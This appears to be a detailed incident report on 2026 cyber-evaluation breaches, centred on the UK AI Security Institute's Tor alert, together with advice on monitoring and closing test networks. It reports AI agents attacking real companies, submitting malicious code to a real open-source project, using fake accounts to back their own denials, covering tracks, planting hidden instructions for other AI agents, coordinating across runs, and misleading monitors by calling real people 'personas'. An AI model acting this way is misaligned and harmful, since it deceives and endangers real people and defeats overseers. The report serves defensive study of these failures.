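Irregular's tests also led to break-ins by other companies' models. OpenAI says Irregular told it on July 29 that an OpenAI model had exploited a real website whose domain matched a fictional target's name. Two days earlier, Anthropic had contacted Irregular about the incidents involving Anthropic's models. Irregular says it reviewed all the relevant logs after working on the issue with a customer, so Anthropic's search probably led to the discovery of the OpenAI incident too.

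Meta's incident became public in August. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, reports that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 broke into a company and changed its internal systems. On August 5, Meta confirmed a break-in, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Meta blamed Irregular for mistakenly giving the model internet access. Meta hasn't disclosed when the break-in happened, who noticed it or how they noticed. Ceylan described it as similar to Anthropic's, which would mean that nobody caught it at the time, but she doesn't work for Meta. Meta told TechCrunch that it was still investigating and planned to publish a retrospective.

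Martin (2026) reports in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that on August 7 Irregular declined to say whether other clients had had the same problem. Six weeks later, Google confirmed that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems in May. The exercise's invented company again shared its name with a real business. Gemini got into one system by guessing passwords and into the other two with login details left in a public repository. Sabin reports that the model stopped once it had identified the companies as real.

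An Irregular spokesperson told Axios that the firm notified all "relevant labs" in late July. If that included Google, it was notified about two to three months after the break-ins. The public learned of the break-ins on September 18, when Google confirmed a Wall Street Journal report. Google hasn't disclosed whether its own staff noticed anything before Irregular contacted the company.

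## The Tor alert at the UK AI Security Institute

On the morning of July 28, 2026, security monitoring at AISI flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, the anonymity network. Staff investigated and found an agent trying to get malicious code into a real open-source project. They stopped every run within an hour. By then, agents had been acting outside their test scope for more than two days.

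### An open test with the filters off

AISI was comparing a new cyber range with one it already used. It ran seven models across the two ranges for a total of 122 runs, on virtual machines that kept the agents away from its other systems. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which filter dangerous hacking requests, as OpenAI had done for ExploitGym. It had also allowed internet access. Both choices were meant to measure the most each model could do. No agent tried to break out of its sandbox or attack AISI, and none needed to do so to reach the internet, since that access was permitted.

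In some runs, a mistake in the task prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. Some of Anthropic's agents had also started looking elsewhere when their targets became unreachable, so a task that looks impossible seems to raise the risk that an agent will leave its scope. But some of AISI's agents did so even when they had the instructions needed to solve the challenge as intended.

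### The first hour

The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes of the alert and soon found a malicious pull request (a proposed code change) that the agent had submitted on GitHub. AISI declared an incident, stopped all related tests and cut off internal access to the most capable models. Within an hour of the alert, it had ended every run and isolated the relevant machines.

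The traffic alone could not have led the team to the pull request, because someone watching the test machine can't see the final destination of a Tor connection. The alert identified a machine, and the team then had to find the run on it and read the transcript. AISI also stopped every run, not just the one it had found, which was sensible because it didn't yet know how many other agents had done something similar. At OpenAI in June, on-call staff had correctly traced an alert to misbehaving agents but let the run continue.

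### What the full review found

Over the following hours and days, AISI went through all 122 runs with automated transcript scans and expert reviewers. It found 19 off-scope actions in 10 runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs that left scope | Off-scope actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 (8%) | 19 |

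Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's long attempt to attack the open-source project, so they were not 19 separate failures. The runs weren't independent, because some agents followed instructions that an earlier one had left. A Mythos 5 agent working alone might leave its scope less often than 21% of the time. The other five models had no off-scope runs in a combined 44, but their true combined rate could plausibly be as high as 7%.

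Later simulations produced a similar ranking of the two models. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 100 simulated hacking challenges, each with an in-scope target. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an out-of-scope party in 60% of its runs, compared with 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents began with a summary of failed attempts at the challenge, which may have raised the rates, so these figures don't predict how often real tests will go wrong. The newer Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3% of runs. But the newer Anthropic models also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test, which may account for some of the improvement.

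### How AISI rated the harm

AISI assessed each of the 19 actions for its potential to cause real-world harm. It considered the attempt to insert malicious code the most serious and described four kinds of behaviour as the most significant. The outcomes below come from AISI's account and from Willison's description of a diagram in AISI's technical report.

| Behaviour | What happened |
|---|---|
| Submitting malicious code to an open-source project and using fake identities to get it approved | A human maintainer refused the code |
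| Sending messages and files to real people so that they or their AI coding tools would run malicious code | AISI found no resulting harm |
| Planting hidden instructions for other people's AI coding agents | A suspicious outsider tested the code in an isolated environment, which the agent could briefly access |
| Leaving public offers of collaboration for other agents in the test | Later agents found the messages and reused what the first agent had left behind |

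AISI found no evidence that any of this caused real-world harm, though some actions had a limited effect in contained circumstances. It acknowledged that several attempts came close to succeeding, and that vigilant people stopped them when no technical barrier would have reliably done so. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes AISI as saying it had never seen such severe unprompted deception aimed at a real person.

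The public messages are harder to rate than the other three actions. A note on GitHub hurts nobody directly, but this one helped other agents continue outside their scope. Testers who rate each action only by the harm it could do to outsiders may underrate actions that spread the behaviour to other runs.

### Measuring the delay

AISI dates the off-scope behaviour to July 25–28. The alert came more than 48 hours and up to about three and a half days after the first action, depending on what time on July 25 it occurred. The AI Incident Database's *AI Security Institute (United Kingdom)* gives July 26 as the starting date, which would make the delay between one and two and a half days. AISI had the transcripts, so its date is probably more accurate.

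The timeline of the attack on the open-source project covers 34.5 hours and ends with the agent trying to cover its tracks. Since AISI had ended every run within an hour of the alert, the timeline must have started at least 33.5 hours before the alert. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) describes this as 34 hours of trying to plant the code, which slightly overstates the time because the agent first had to find a project to attack.

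| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| First off-scope action in any run to the alert | 2 to 3.5 days, using AISI's dates |
| Start of the open-source attack timeline to the alert | At least 33.5 hours |
| Alert to the start of the review | Minutes |
| Alert to the end of all runs | Within 1 hour |

The weekend alone doesn't explain the delay, although July 25 was a Saturday. If the alert came before noon on Tuesday, the timeline must have started by about 2:30 on Monday morning. The agent was therefore active throughout Monday, a normal working day, without setting off an alert.

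AISI deserves credit for stopping the runs in an hour, but stopping them in half an hour would have cut the total time that agents spent outside their scope by only about 1%. An alert when the agent submitted its code could have cut that time by many hours.

A student at the University of Texas at Dallas probably noticed the attack before the alert at AISI. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, the student warned the project's maintainer that the pull request contained malware. The agent publicly denied this, used a second account to support its denial and edited its earlier activity to look harmless. All of this could have happened in the last hour before AISI stopped the runs, but that seems less likely. The student presumably could not have known that the account belonged to a government test, so the warning went only to the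 project.

### How to recognise Tor traffic

Tor forwards a connection through a series of relays, which are machines run by volunteers. Suppose an agent on the test machine 10.0.4.17 uses Tor to visit GitHub.

1. The Tor program on the test machine downloads the current list of relays and chooses three of them.
2. It wraps the data in three layers of encryption, one for each relay.
3. The test machine sends the data to the first relay, which removes one layer and passes the rest to the second. The second does the same and passes it to the third.
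4. The third relay removes the last layer and connects to GitHub. GitHub's records contain the third relay's address and not the test machine's.

The test machine's flow log records only the connection to the first relay. Suppose the entry is a 2 MB transfer to 203.0.113.77 on port 443 at 09:12. Port 443 is the normal port for encrypted web traffic, so the entry looks ordinary until someone checks the address against the relay list.

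Anyone can make this comparison, because Tor publishes its list of relays so that users' programs can find them. A detection rule looks up each outbound connection's destination address and port in the list and raises an alert if both match a relay. If the rule checked only the address, it could raise an alert for a visit to a website that a volunteer runs on the same machine as a relay. The rule needs the list that was current when the connection opened, because relays come and go and Tor publishes a new list every hour.

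Testers also need a list that includes entry relays, because a test machine connects to Tor through one. Many websites use a shorter list of exit relays, the ones that make the final connection, to identify visitors who arrive through Tor. Entry relays often aren't on that list, so a rule that used only exit relays could miss most outbound Tor connections.

Tor's old relay lists are public, so testers can run the same comparison on flow logs from months ago. This takes much less compute than having a model read millions of transcripts, but it finds only the runs that used Tor.

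The connection itself can provide more evidence. Tor's opening handshake normally includes a randomly generated website name that the test machine never looks up, so testers can search for names that appear in a handshake but not in the DNS log. Tor also packs data into fixed-size units of about 500 bytes, which produces a recognisable pattern in packet sizes. Flow logs give only totals, so testers would need to record individual packets to see this pattern. Both features are weaker evidence than a match with the list, because other privacy software can produce similar traffic.

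Process logs give more direct evidence of Tor use if the agent hasn't altered them. They may record that Tor was installed, that a program called `tor` started, or that commands sent other programs' traffic through local port 9050, Tor's default. Some Tor entry points aren't on the public list, so a rule based only on that list can miss Tor traffic.

AISI says the alert was for unusual data transfers leaving its systems through Tor. The trigger could have been a match with the Tor relay list, a rule about data volume, or both.

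### Tor in ordinary test runs

Many people use Tor for good reasons. Journalists use it to protect their sources, and people in countries that censor the internet use it to reach blocked sites. On a university or office network, a Tor connection may mean only that someone wants privacy.

An agent on a disposable test machine usually has little reason to use Tor. It has no personal privacy to protect, and it can't use Tor to reach a simulated target at a private address such as 10.0.6.20, because the last relay is on the public internet, where private addresses don't work. Most tools are also available directly from package registries and code-hosting sites. An agent might still try Tor for a harmless reason, such as downloading a tool from a site that blocks connections from cloud companies. A few tests may require Tor, such as those that ask the agent to investigate a site that exists only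 on Tor.

Testers can check how rare Tor is by counting the reference runs that contacted a Tor relay. If none did, the true share is below about 3 divided by the number of runs, with 95% confidence. That limit is 7.5% for 40 runs and 1% for 300. Forty clean runs are therefore too few to show that Tor is rare, though there are good reasons to expect it to be. If a task requires Tor, testers can record that in the task's egress policy and turn off the Tor alert for that task only.

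### What the alert caught and what it missed

The agent used Tor to get around some network restrictions on GitHub, which AISI says first triggered its alert. AISI reports no earlier alert from the agent's other traffic. The table lists the agent's main activities and the rules that might have flagged them.

| Activity | Likely outbound traffic | Rule that might flag it |
|---|---|---|
| Searching GitHub for a project | Small requests to a site that agents also use for tools | None |
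| Submitting malicious code | A small upload to the same site | Uploads to a site needed only for downloads |
| Posting comments and hidden instructions | Small posts to the same site | The same upload rule, if a proxy can read the requests |
| Emailing the maintainers | Connections to an email provider | Destinations outside the range and the permitted list |
| Sending five files to the maintainers | Uploads to a file-transfer service | First-seen destinations |
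| Getting round GitHub's restrictions | A connection to a Tor relay | Known Tor relays, or unusual data transfers |

The most harmful activity thus produced some of the most ordinary traffic, while using Tor to reach GitHub did no damage in itself.

The alert also depended on GitHub, whose defences caused the agent to use a method that AISI's monitoring could recognise. If GitHub had accepted all of the agent's traffic directly, the agent would have had less reason to use Tor, and AISI might have received no alert from this run.

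The Tor rule and the upload rule work best together. An inspecting proxy can't read requests sent through Tor, so the upload rule misses code that an agent submits that way, but the Tor rule can detect the connection. If the agent connects to GitHub directly, only the upload rule can help.

### Good monitoring or good luck

AISI says that general monitoring detected the traffic after the fact, and that monitoring built to track the test as it ran could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. It is now introducing that kind of monitoring.

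There is still a good case for general monitoring. The alert didn't depend on anyone predicting that an agent would attack an open-source project, and it came within days, while Anthropic's break-ins went unnoticed for weeks or months. It also wasn't pure chance that AISI was watching for this sort of traffic, since security teams know Tor as a warning sign.

But AISI's monitoring apparently missed another familiar sign, the use of public tunnelling services. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that four Mythos 5 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol used these services to expose attack tools to the internet. A rule for tunnel providers' names could have raised an alert in at least five runs, but AISI reports no such alert.

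Luck probably helped AISI detect the problem, because so many agents misbehaved in the same batch. Suppose the supply-chain run was the only one of the ten off-scope runs to use Tor, and that one in ten such runs will do so in future. A batch with ten off-scope runs would then have a 65% chance of producing at least one Tor alert, and a batch with only one would have a 10% chance. These figures are rough, because the rate comes from a single case. With fewer off-scope runs, AISI might have found nothing until someone reviewed the transcripts or an outsider complained.

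General monitoring also varies a lot in quality. In an earlier exercise, AISI had AI agents look for misconfigurations in a copy of its cloud platform. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agents' activity as a security event. A more advanced system, which scanned the cloud environment and had sensors on the machines, flagged unexpected traffic and repeated attempts to assume credentials. A standard alerting product therefore might not have caught what AISI's monitoring caught in July.

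The agent's account of its actions could still mislead purpose-built monitoring, as it misled Anthropic's monitor. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas". In long runs, the test software periodically summarizes the agent's earlier work so that the agent can continue. Järviniemi and colleagues found that these summaries also used words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people. A monitor that read only the latest summary could easily have concluded that the whole attack was simulated.

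Järviniemi and colleagues also replayed the incident in simulation, adding up to 16 pieces of information to the summary that pointed to the maintainer being a real person. With all 16, Mythos 5 continued its attack in every one of 25 runs. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Across the models they tested, 11% to 57% of the attacking runs included explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. A monitor that relied on agents mentioning such harm would have missed between 43% and 89% of the attacks, depending on the model.

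Asking the agent directly doesn't solve this. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often gave poor reasons for saying no. In 86% of its answers, it cited records of common websites in the range's DNS cache as evidence that the maintainer was working from inside the range. But several machines shared the cache, and nothing in it linked the lookups to the maintainer.

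Network records can also reveal failed attempts. When Mythos 5 didn't complete an attack in the 100 simulated challenges, the main reason it gave was a practical obstacle rather than the possible harm. In one run, it stopped partly because the network blocked port 25, which mail servers use to send email to one another. On a real test network, the firewall could log each blocked connection, even though no email was sent.

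## Accounts and provider registrations in the AISI runs

AISI's agents opened several GitHub accounts and others with DNS and tunnelling providers. An agent on a disposable test machine rarely needs a new account anywhere, so a registration is a useful warning sign, and it can come early in an attack. In the simulated challenges that Järviniemi and colleagues ran, creating a fake identity was the third of five attack stages and the first with any effect outside the test. Claude Opus 4.8 created one in 54 of 200 runs but went on to influence a human reviewer in only 11. The gap was smaller for other models, and a length limit cut short many of the Opus 4.8 runs.

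### The GitHub accounts

In the run behind the Tor alert, Mythos 5 created several GitHub accounts under false names. One submitted the malicious pull request, and a second posed as an independent reviewer to support the first account's denial. Willison describes a diagram in AISI's technical report that shows the agent planning to post the second account's comment a few minutes after the denial, so that the two would look unconnected. The first account then thanked the second for checking.

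iTnews reports that the agent created accounts through Tor. The account behind the pull request must have existed before AISI's alert, because staff found the pull request soon after the alert. If the agent registered that account through Tor, its first Tor connection probably didn't trigger the alert. The monitoring may have reacted only to a larger transfer, which would fit AISI's description of "unusual data transfers".

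Another Mythos 5 run left far more behind. *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, by the risk-management company Chaos Labs, reports that the agent created 145 repositories (project folders), 33 releases (packaged versions for download), four public gists (short shared text files) and four organisations (shared accounts that group projects). These counts rely on Chaos Labs' account because AISI's public summary doesn't include them.

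Gooding's *UK Cyber Test* and Chaos Labs both report that, in the same run, malicious package files from the agent's repositories ran inside at least 53 containers belonging to Dependabot, GitHub's service for keeping software dependencies up to date. GitHub builds these containers to run untrusted code, and AISI found no evidence that the agent's code escaped them.

The agent also put an access token in a public gist so that its malicious code could communicate with it through GitHub. An access token lets a program use an account without the password. Agents in other runs found the token, took control of the account, and left one another instructions in a shared repository. GitHub later suspended the account, and Mythos 5 appealed while posing as a human.

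### GPT-5.6 Sol's two off-scope actions

GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the agents that reused the token, and AISI counted two off-scope actions in that run. OpenAI describes both. In the first, the agent used the token to check whether a system inside the range was regularly contacting GitHub or another update service. It also tried to recover an account and get around request limits, and it registered accounts with outside DNS and tunnelling providers.

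In the second, the agent used a public tunnelling service to expose a DNS server running on its test machine. The server held attack code for a known flaw in software on the range. The agent presumably hoped that a machine on the range would query the server and receive the code. A DNS server normally receives such queries only for names it is responsible for. The agent may have registered with a DNS provider because an account there lets the holder direct a name's queries to a chosen server.

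According to OpenAI, the set-up "did not work", and there is no evidence that any real resolver (a machine that looks up names for others) queried the server. OpenAI doesn't explain why the set-up failed. It says the infrastructure was gone when the test ended, but doesn't say whether anyone closed the provider accounts. Destroying the test machine stops the server and the tunnel program but leaves accounts with other companies open.

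AISI classed these actions as unsanctioned because the task didn't require them and they involved real outside accounts and services. On that reasoning, a registration can be out of scope even if the agent achieves nothing with it.

### What an account gives an agent

Testers can delete a virtual machine in seconds, but an account and everything published under it stay online until someone removes them. AISI had to work with GitHub to remove what the agents had left and to notify the users the agents had contacted.

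Forgotten tokens can also stay valid for a long time. Ee Durbin, an administrator of the Python Package Index, describes one in *Incident Report: Leaked GitHub Personal Access Token* (2024). A file that Durbin published in March 2023 contained a token with administrator access to the index's own code repositories. Nobody reported the leak until June 2024. Durbin then revoked the token immediately and found no sign of misuse, but for almost 16 months anyone who found the file could have used the token.

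An account also gives the agent an identity, which it can use to approach strangers who would ignore an anonymous message. With two accounts, it can appear to have independent support. An account can also provide infrastructure that the sandbox lacks, such as a public web address or a place to publish software that other people's machines will download.

Accounts can also link runs that testers meant to keep separate. AISI's virtual machines kept the agents apart, but every agent with internet access could read the same public gist. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) tested how readily agents use a shared channel, in a simplified version of the OpenAI incident. The researchers put 70 agents running Claude Haiku 4.5 in separate containers on an offline network. The configuration listed a message board, and no rule prohibited messages. Half of the agents lacked a key they needed.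 All 35 of these read other agents' posts on the board, and 11 posted a request for the key. The first request appeared about a minute into the run. AISI's agents had the harder task of finding a channel on the public internet, and a few did.

Linked runs can spoil a test's results as well as its containment. If one agent publishes a working attack, later agents may succeed by copying it, which would lead testers to overestimate what a model can do alone. This probably didn't inflate Mythos 5's scores, because the model didn't capture the flag in any of its off-scope runs, according to a reader's summary of the technical report in the comments on Schneier's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026).

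### The records of one registration

Suppose an agent on the test machine 10.0.4.17 signs up with tunnel.example, a fictional tunnel provider. The table compares what testers can find when the proxy inspects traffic with what they can find when it only forwards encrypted traffic.

| Time | Step | With inspection | Without inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:02:10 | Visits the sign-up page | Proxy log: GET request for tunnel.example/signup | DNS and proxy logs: the name tunnel.example, but not the page |
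| 11:02:48 | Submits the form | Proxy log: POST request to the same page, with the email address if the proxy stores content | No separate entry |
| 11:03:30 | Confirms by email | Proxy log: a webmail message, then a request for the confirmation link | Proxy log: a connection to a mail provider |
| 11:03:41 | Receives a key | Proxy log: the page that contains the key, if the proxy stores content | No separate entry |
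| 11:05:02 | Uses the key for the first time | Process log: the tunnel program starts; proxy log: the request and its key, if the program accepts inspection | Process log: the tunnel program starts; proxy log: a connection to tunnel.example |

Without inspection, the network records don't show the sign-up form or the key. The visit to the sign-up page looks like any other visit to the site, and the email confirmation appears only as a connection to a mail provider. The tunnel provider sends the confirmation message to the mail provider, so it never crosses the test network as email. Only the first use still leaves a clear trace.

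The transcript may contain all five steps, and testers can search it for keys. Many services start their keys with a fixed prefix, such as "ghp_" for one common type of GitHub token. But if a script completes a registration without printing anything, the transcript may include only the command that started the script.

The missing steps matter less for tunnel providers than for GitHub. Few tasks require a tunnel provider, so any contact with one is worth investigating even if testers can't tell which page the agent opened. GitHub registrations are much harder to detect because agents register on the same site that supplies their tools, so without inspection a registration looks like an ordinary visit. If the agent registers through Tor, an inspecting proxy can't read the steps either, and testers have to rely on the Tor connection, the process log and the transcript.

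Testers can see the email step of a registration if they give the agent a mailbox on a server they control. The server keeps a copy of every confirmation message sent there, even if the proxy can't read the agent's web traffic. An agent could still look for a different mailbox, as Mythos 5 did in Anthropic's test, but the rule on destinations outside the range should flag that search.

Failed registrations are also worth monitoring. In one of Järviniemi and colleagues' simulated runs, Mythos 5 gave up on its planned attack partly because it couldn't get an email account or pass GitHub's check for automated sign-ups. A rule that triggers only when a key appears would have missed this run, but repeated form submissions to the same provider would have revealed what the agent was trying to do.

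### Reused accounts

When GPT-5.6 Sol picked up the token, it skipped the first four steps in the table. It had an account without registering one, so a rule that flagged only registrations would have missed the agent until it signed up with the other providers. OpenAI's agents had also relied on other people's accounts during the attack on Hugging Face.

Testers can cover both cases by looking for undeclared accounts instead of new ones. They keep a list of every login and key they have issued, and the inspecting proxy checks each request against it. A key that isn't on the list raises an alert, however the agent got it. The list can hold a fingerprint of each key (a short code calculated from it), so a leak doesn't expose the keys.

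Finding a key is different from using it, because agents in hacking tests search for passwords all the time and may find a real one by accident. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) makes a similar distinction in its grading guide. In one example, an agent whose own token has expired searches for other credentials, finds a colleague's token marked "do not share" and uses it to open a pull request. The guide classes this as severe, although the user had asked for the pull request. In another example, an agent searches credential stores but doesn't use anyone else's credentials, and the guide does not class this as a violation. This suggests that a test environment should raise an alert when an undeclared key appears in an outgoing request, and keep a record of keys that appear only in the agent's search results.

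This method needs inspection because the key travels in the encrypted part of the request. Without inspection, testers can search transcripts for keys and score the volume sent to each site. Neither reliably detects a few small requests made by a script.

### Signals at the provider

A provider can see activity that testers miss, including what happens after an agent's machine is gone. For example, the agents created 145 repositories during off-scope activity that lasted at most about three and a half days, an average of at least one every 35 minutes. Automated accounts sometimes create repositories this quickly for legitimate reasons, such as setting one up for each student in a university course. But those repositories usually start from the same template and belong to an established organisation, so a provider can often tell them apart from an agent's.

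Accounts that endorse each other are harder to judge, because the link may be innocent. Two classmates may register on the same afternoon and review each other's code. The AISI case was more suspicious because the second account appeared in a dispute about malware and supported the account under suspicion. A provider can check when both accounts registered, whether they have dealt with anyone else, and whether they signed in from the same IP address. A shared address is weak evidence if it belongs to a Tor relay, since many unrelated people use the same relay.

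Account age is also weak evidence. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026), a study of text on GitHub that addresses AI agents, identified 43 attacks, which didn't come from throwaway accounts. Datadog's *Coordinated GitHub API enumeration and access token abuse* (2026) describes campaigns that use GitHub to collect information about companies, often through years-old accounts or tokens stolen from legitimate users. Most of the requests are for public data, so they look like ordinary traffic. Both findings concern attackers on the open internet. AISI's agents did create new accounts, but an account that one agent opens today could be years old by the time another agent finds its token.

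GitHub suspended one of the AISI accounts, probably before AISI knew that anything was wrong. Mythos 5 could appeal against the suspension only while it was running, and AISI ended every run within an hour of the Tor alert. GitHub presumably sent any notice to the address the agent had given. If AISI had monitored that mailbox, the notice could have served as an alert.

### How testers and providers can notify each other

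Before a test, testers can send each provider a security contact, the test dates, the IP addresses their traffic will come from and the names of any accounts they plan to use. If the provider then suspends an account that signed in from one of those addresses, it can call the testers. This doesn't work for an agent that connects through Tor, because the provider receives the Tor relay's address. Keeping the information up to date also takes some effort, so this makes most sense for the few providers that agents use constantly, such as code-hosting sites.

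After an incident, testers should first have any exposed tokens revoked. Deleting the gist isn't enough, because other agents or strangers may already have copied the token. The testers should then ask the provider to preserve its records before removing anything, since the deleted repositories may be the best evidence of what the agents published. A useful report gives the account names, repository URLs, times in UTC and external IP addresses the test machines used. The provider can then look for other accounts with the same email address and identify the users who downloaded the agent's files.

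AISI told GitHub about the activity before publishing its write-up on August 4, and GitHub confirmed that some of the activity broke its terms of service. The reader who commented on Schneier's post writes that AISI also brought in the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI.

Model developers need prompt notice too, so they can check whether the same accounts appear in their own tests. OpenAI says AISI told it on August 3, six days after the alert. The token that GPT-5.6 Sol reused had come from another developer's model, so neither developer could have reconstructed the whole sequence from its own records. OpenAI plans to review how it and outside testers agree on handling credentials, and to set clearer rules for reporting incidents.

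### False alarms and declared accounts

Some tasks legitimately need an account, for example because a tool is available only to registered users or a search service requires a key. Many practice networks also include websites with their own sign-up pages, and registering on one of those is part of the exercise. Testers can exclude these sites from alerts by address. For real sign-up pages, they should alert on submitted forms rather than on every visit, because sites often redirect visitors to a sign-up page when they try to open something else.

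Testers can register the remaining real accounts before the test and issue them to the agents. They record each account's name, its permissions, the run that may use it and the date it expires. The agent then has no legitimate reason to register an undeclared account. This removes most of the false alarms without turning off the rule. It also clarifies what the agent may do. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports ambiguities in how each side expected internet-enabled tests to run, and a written list of accounts would resolve some of them in advance.

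Each run should have its own key. If a key issued to run 12 appears in a request from run 30, the testers know that the two runs are linked and can stop both. A shared key would hide this link, as the shared Artifactory login did at OpenAI. Separate accounts make such links even clearer but may need the provider's agreement. GitHub's terms, for instance, let a person set up an account for automated use but don't let a program register one.

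An agent may also leak or misuse a declared account. A token that can only download code is enough for most tasks and wouldn't let the agent submit a pull request. Testers can also keep the key behind a proxy, as the web version of Claude Code does, so the agent never holds a key it could post in a gist. If the task requires uploads, the agent can still use a declared account to send malicious code to a stranger. The account itself won't look wrong, so testers have to check which repository each upload went to.

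## Closing the network: changes at AISI and Australian guidance

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the July incident and spent about two months improving its security. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, published on October 1, 2026, the first phase of that work was complete and most testing could resume. Agents taking AISI's cyber tests no longer have internet access.

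### What AISI changed

In August, AISI had promised finer network controls that would keep its cyber ranges realistic, and said staff would have to justify internet access rather than allow it by default. It already used such controls in all its other tests. The October rule is stricter and gives agentic cyber tests no internet access.

AISI blocks outbound traffic both inside the sandbox and in the rules of the cloud network around it. If someone misconfigures one layer, as happened at Irregular, the other should still hold. The cloud rules also help with detection, because none of the agent's outbound traffic should reach them when the sandbox works properly. A refusal recorded there suggests the sandbox's own block has failed, and testers should fix that block even if the connection was harmless.

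Closing a cloud network mostly means leaving out connections. For isolated sandboxes, AWS recommends a separate account, machines without public addresses, and no internet gateways. It also advises against private connections to its other cloud services unless the work needs them. Testers can easily overlook those connections because they don't cross the public internet.

AISI also added a language model that monitors each test live and can halt a step. Automated checks now run before each test starts. A useful check of this kind tries to reach an outside site from the test machine and cancels the run if the connection succeeds.

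Two parts of the plan, automatic quarantine of suspect machines and a single platform for logs and alerts, were unfinished on October 1. By October 23, AISI had not announced that either was complete, and its posts from early December are about other subjects. Without automatic quarantine, staff still have to isolate a suspect machine themselves, as they did in July.

### The Australian guidance

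ASD published *Securing AI testing environments* on November 12, mainly for the senior leaders who authorise tests of hacking ability. The guidance focuses on tests where agents have access to code execution, tools, credentials or networks, or where testers have reduced or disabled the model's safeguards. AISI's July test met both conditions.

ASD counts monitoring as part of the harness, so a monitoring failure is a harness failure and a good reason to pause the run, even if the agent has done nothing wrong.

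ASD also recommends threat modelling, which here means working out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access. Testers can turn the result into a logging plan by identifying which record would reveal each kind of misuse and who would receive the alert. If no record would reveal a particular misuse, they need to add a log or remove the access that allows it. GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* summarises ASD's related advice on using agents in cyber defence, which calls for comprehensive logging and continuous monitoring of agents' behaviour, decisions and tool use.

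For emergencies, ASD tells testers to practise their shutdown procedures and make sure operators can isolate systems or stop testing. Stopping a machine ends the agent's activity but can erase evidence held in memory, while isolating it preserves the evidence but leaves programs running. A drill should measure how long the whole shutdown takes. Suppose an operator stops the harness at 10:00, but a program the agent started earlier keeps sending traffic until someone isolates the machine at 10:14. The shutdown took 14 minutes, even though the transcript ended at 10:00.

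ASD also recommends short-lived credentials that staff can revoke quickly. If a key expires after an hour, an agent that finds it in another agent's notes the next day can't use it. This measure covers only keys that testers issue, not accounts that agents open themselves.

### What a blocked attempt reveals

On a closed network, the normal amount of outbound traffic is zero, so testers can investigate every refused connection without calculating a threshold. This works from the first run, which helps with a new model that has no reference runs.

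A single refused connection is stronger evidence that a run has gone off scope if harmless runs rarely produce one. Suppose eight of 100 runs go off scope, roughly the rate in AISI's July test, and four of them try to connect to the outside. The other 92 stay within scope, but software on some of their machines tries to contact the internet by itself.

| Harmless runs with a refused connection | Off-scope runs with one | Chance that an alert is about an off-scope run |
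|---|---|---|
| 55 of 92 | 4 of 8 | 7% |
| 1 of 92 | 4 of 8 | 80% |

The network is closed in both cases, but alerts are far more useful in the second because the testers have dealt with the background software. Four off-scope runs in the example still produced no alert because they never tried to connect. OpenAI's agents, for instance, used Artifactory as a message board without leaving the company's network. To address this, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, recommends using single-use infrastructure and restricting communication between agents to intended channels.

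The same guidance defines a near-miss as an event that did not become an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one. An agent's blocked attempt to log in to a stranger's server would probably qualify, unlike an operating system's blocked update check.

The firewall also records refused connections whatever the agent writes about its plans, which is an advantage over the live monitor. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let monitors catch misbehaving AI systems are weakening. Those monitors typically review an agent's actions and written reasoning. If the trend continues, network records will matter more, but they can't replace a monitor that may notice a plan before the agent acts on it.

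An agent program that runs inside a closed sandbox still needs a connection to its model. In an earlier exercise, AISI ran the agent program OpenClaw with all external access blocked, except through internal proxies to language models. Testers can avoid this by keeping the harness outside the sandbox, as Inspect does. Otherwise, they should permit only model requests through the proxy and investigate anything else sent to it.

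### Software that tries to update itself

A newly started machine can try to contact the internet before the agent has done anything. The operating system checks for updates, the clock syncs with a time server, and some programs send usage statistics to their makers. Python's standard package installer occasionally checks for a newer version of itself. On a closed network, each of these attempts results in a refused connection.

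Testers can identify most of this traffic by running the same machine without an agent for at least as long as a normal run. Any refused connection must then come from the machine's own software. A program that checks for updates once a day may not connect during a six-hour trial, so one trial should last more than 24 hours.

Turning these features off is better than ignoring their alerts. Testers can disable automatic updates and put a time server inside the range. If they can't stop a program from trying to connect, they can write a narrow exception that specifies the program, the destination and the usual interval. The exception should suppress only the alert, and the firewall should still refuse the connection and record it.

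Cases where the agent started the program need the most judgement. These invented records show one run on a closed network.

| Time into the run | Refused connection | Program | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00:41 | A public time server | Clock service | Background software, if the trial without an agent produced it too |
| 0:03:12 | A Python package registry | Package installer, started by the agent | Probably an ordinary attempt to install a tool |
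| 2:17:05 | The operating system's update server | Update service | Background software, if the trial produced it too |
| 5:40:33 | 203.0.113.80, port 22 | A script the agent wrote | Possible off-scope activity; read the transcript now |

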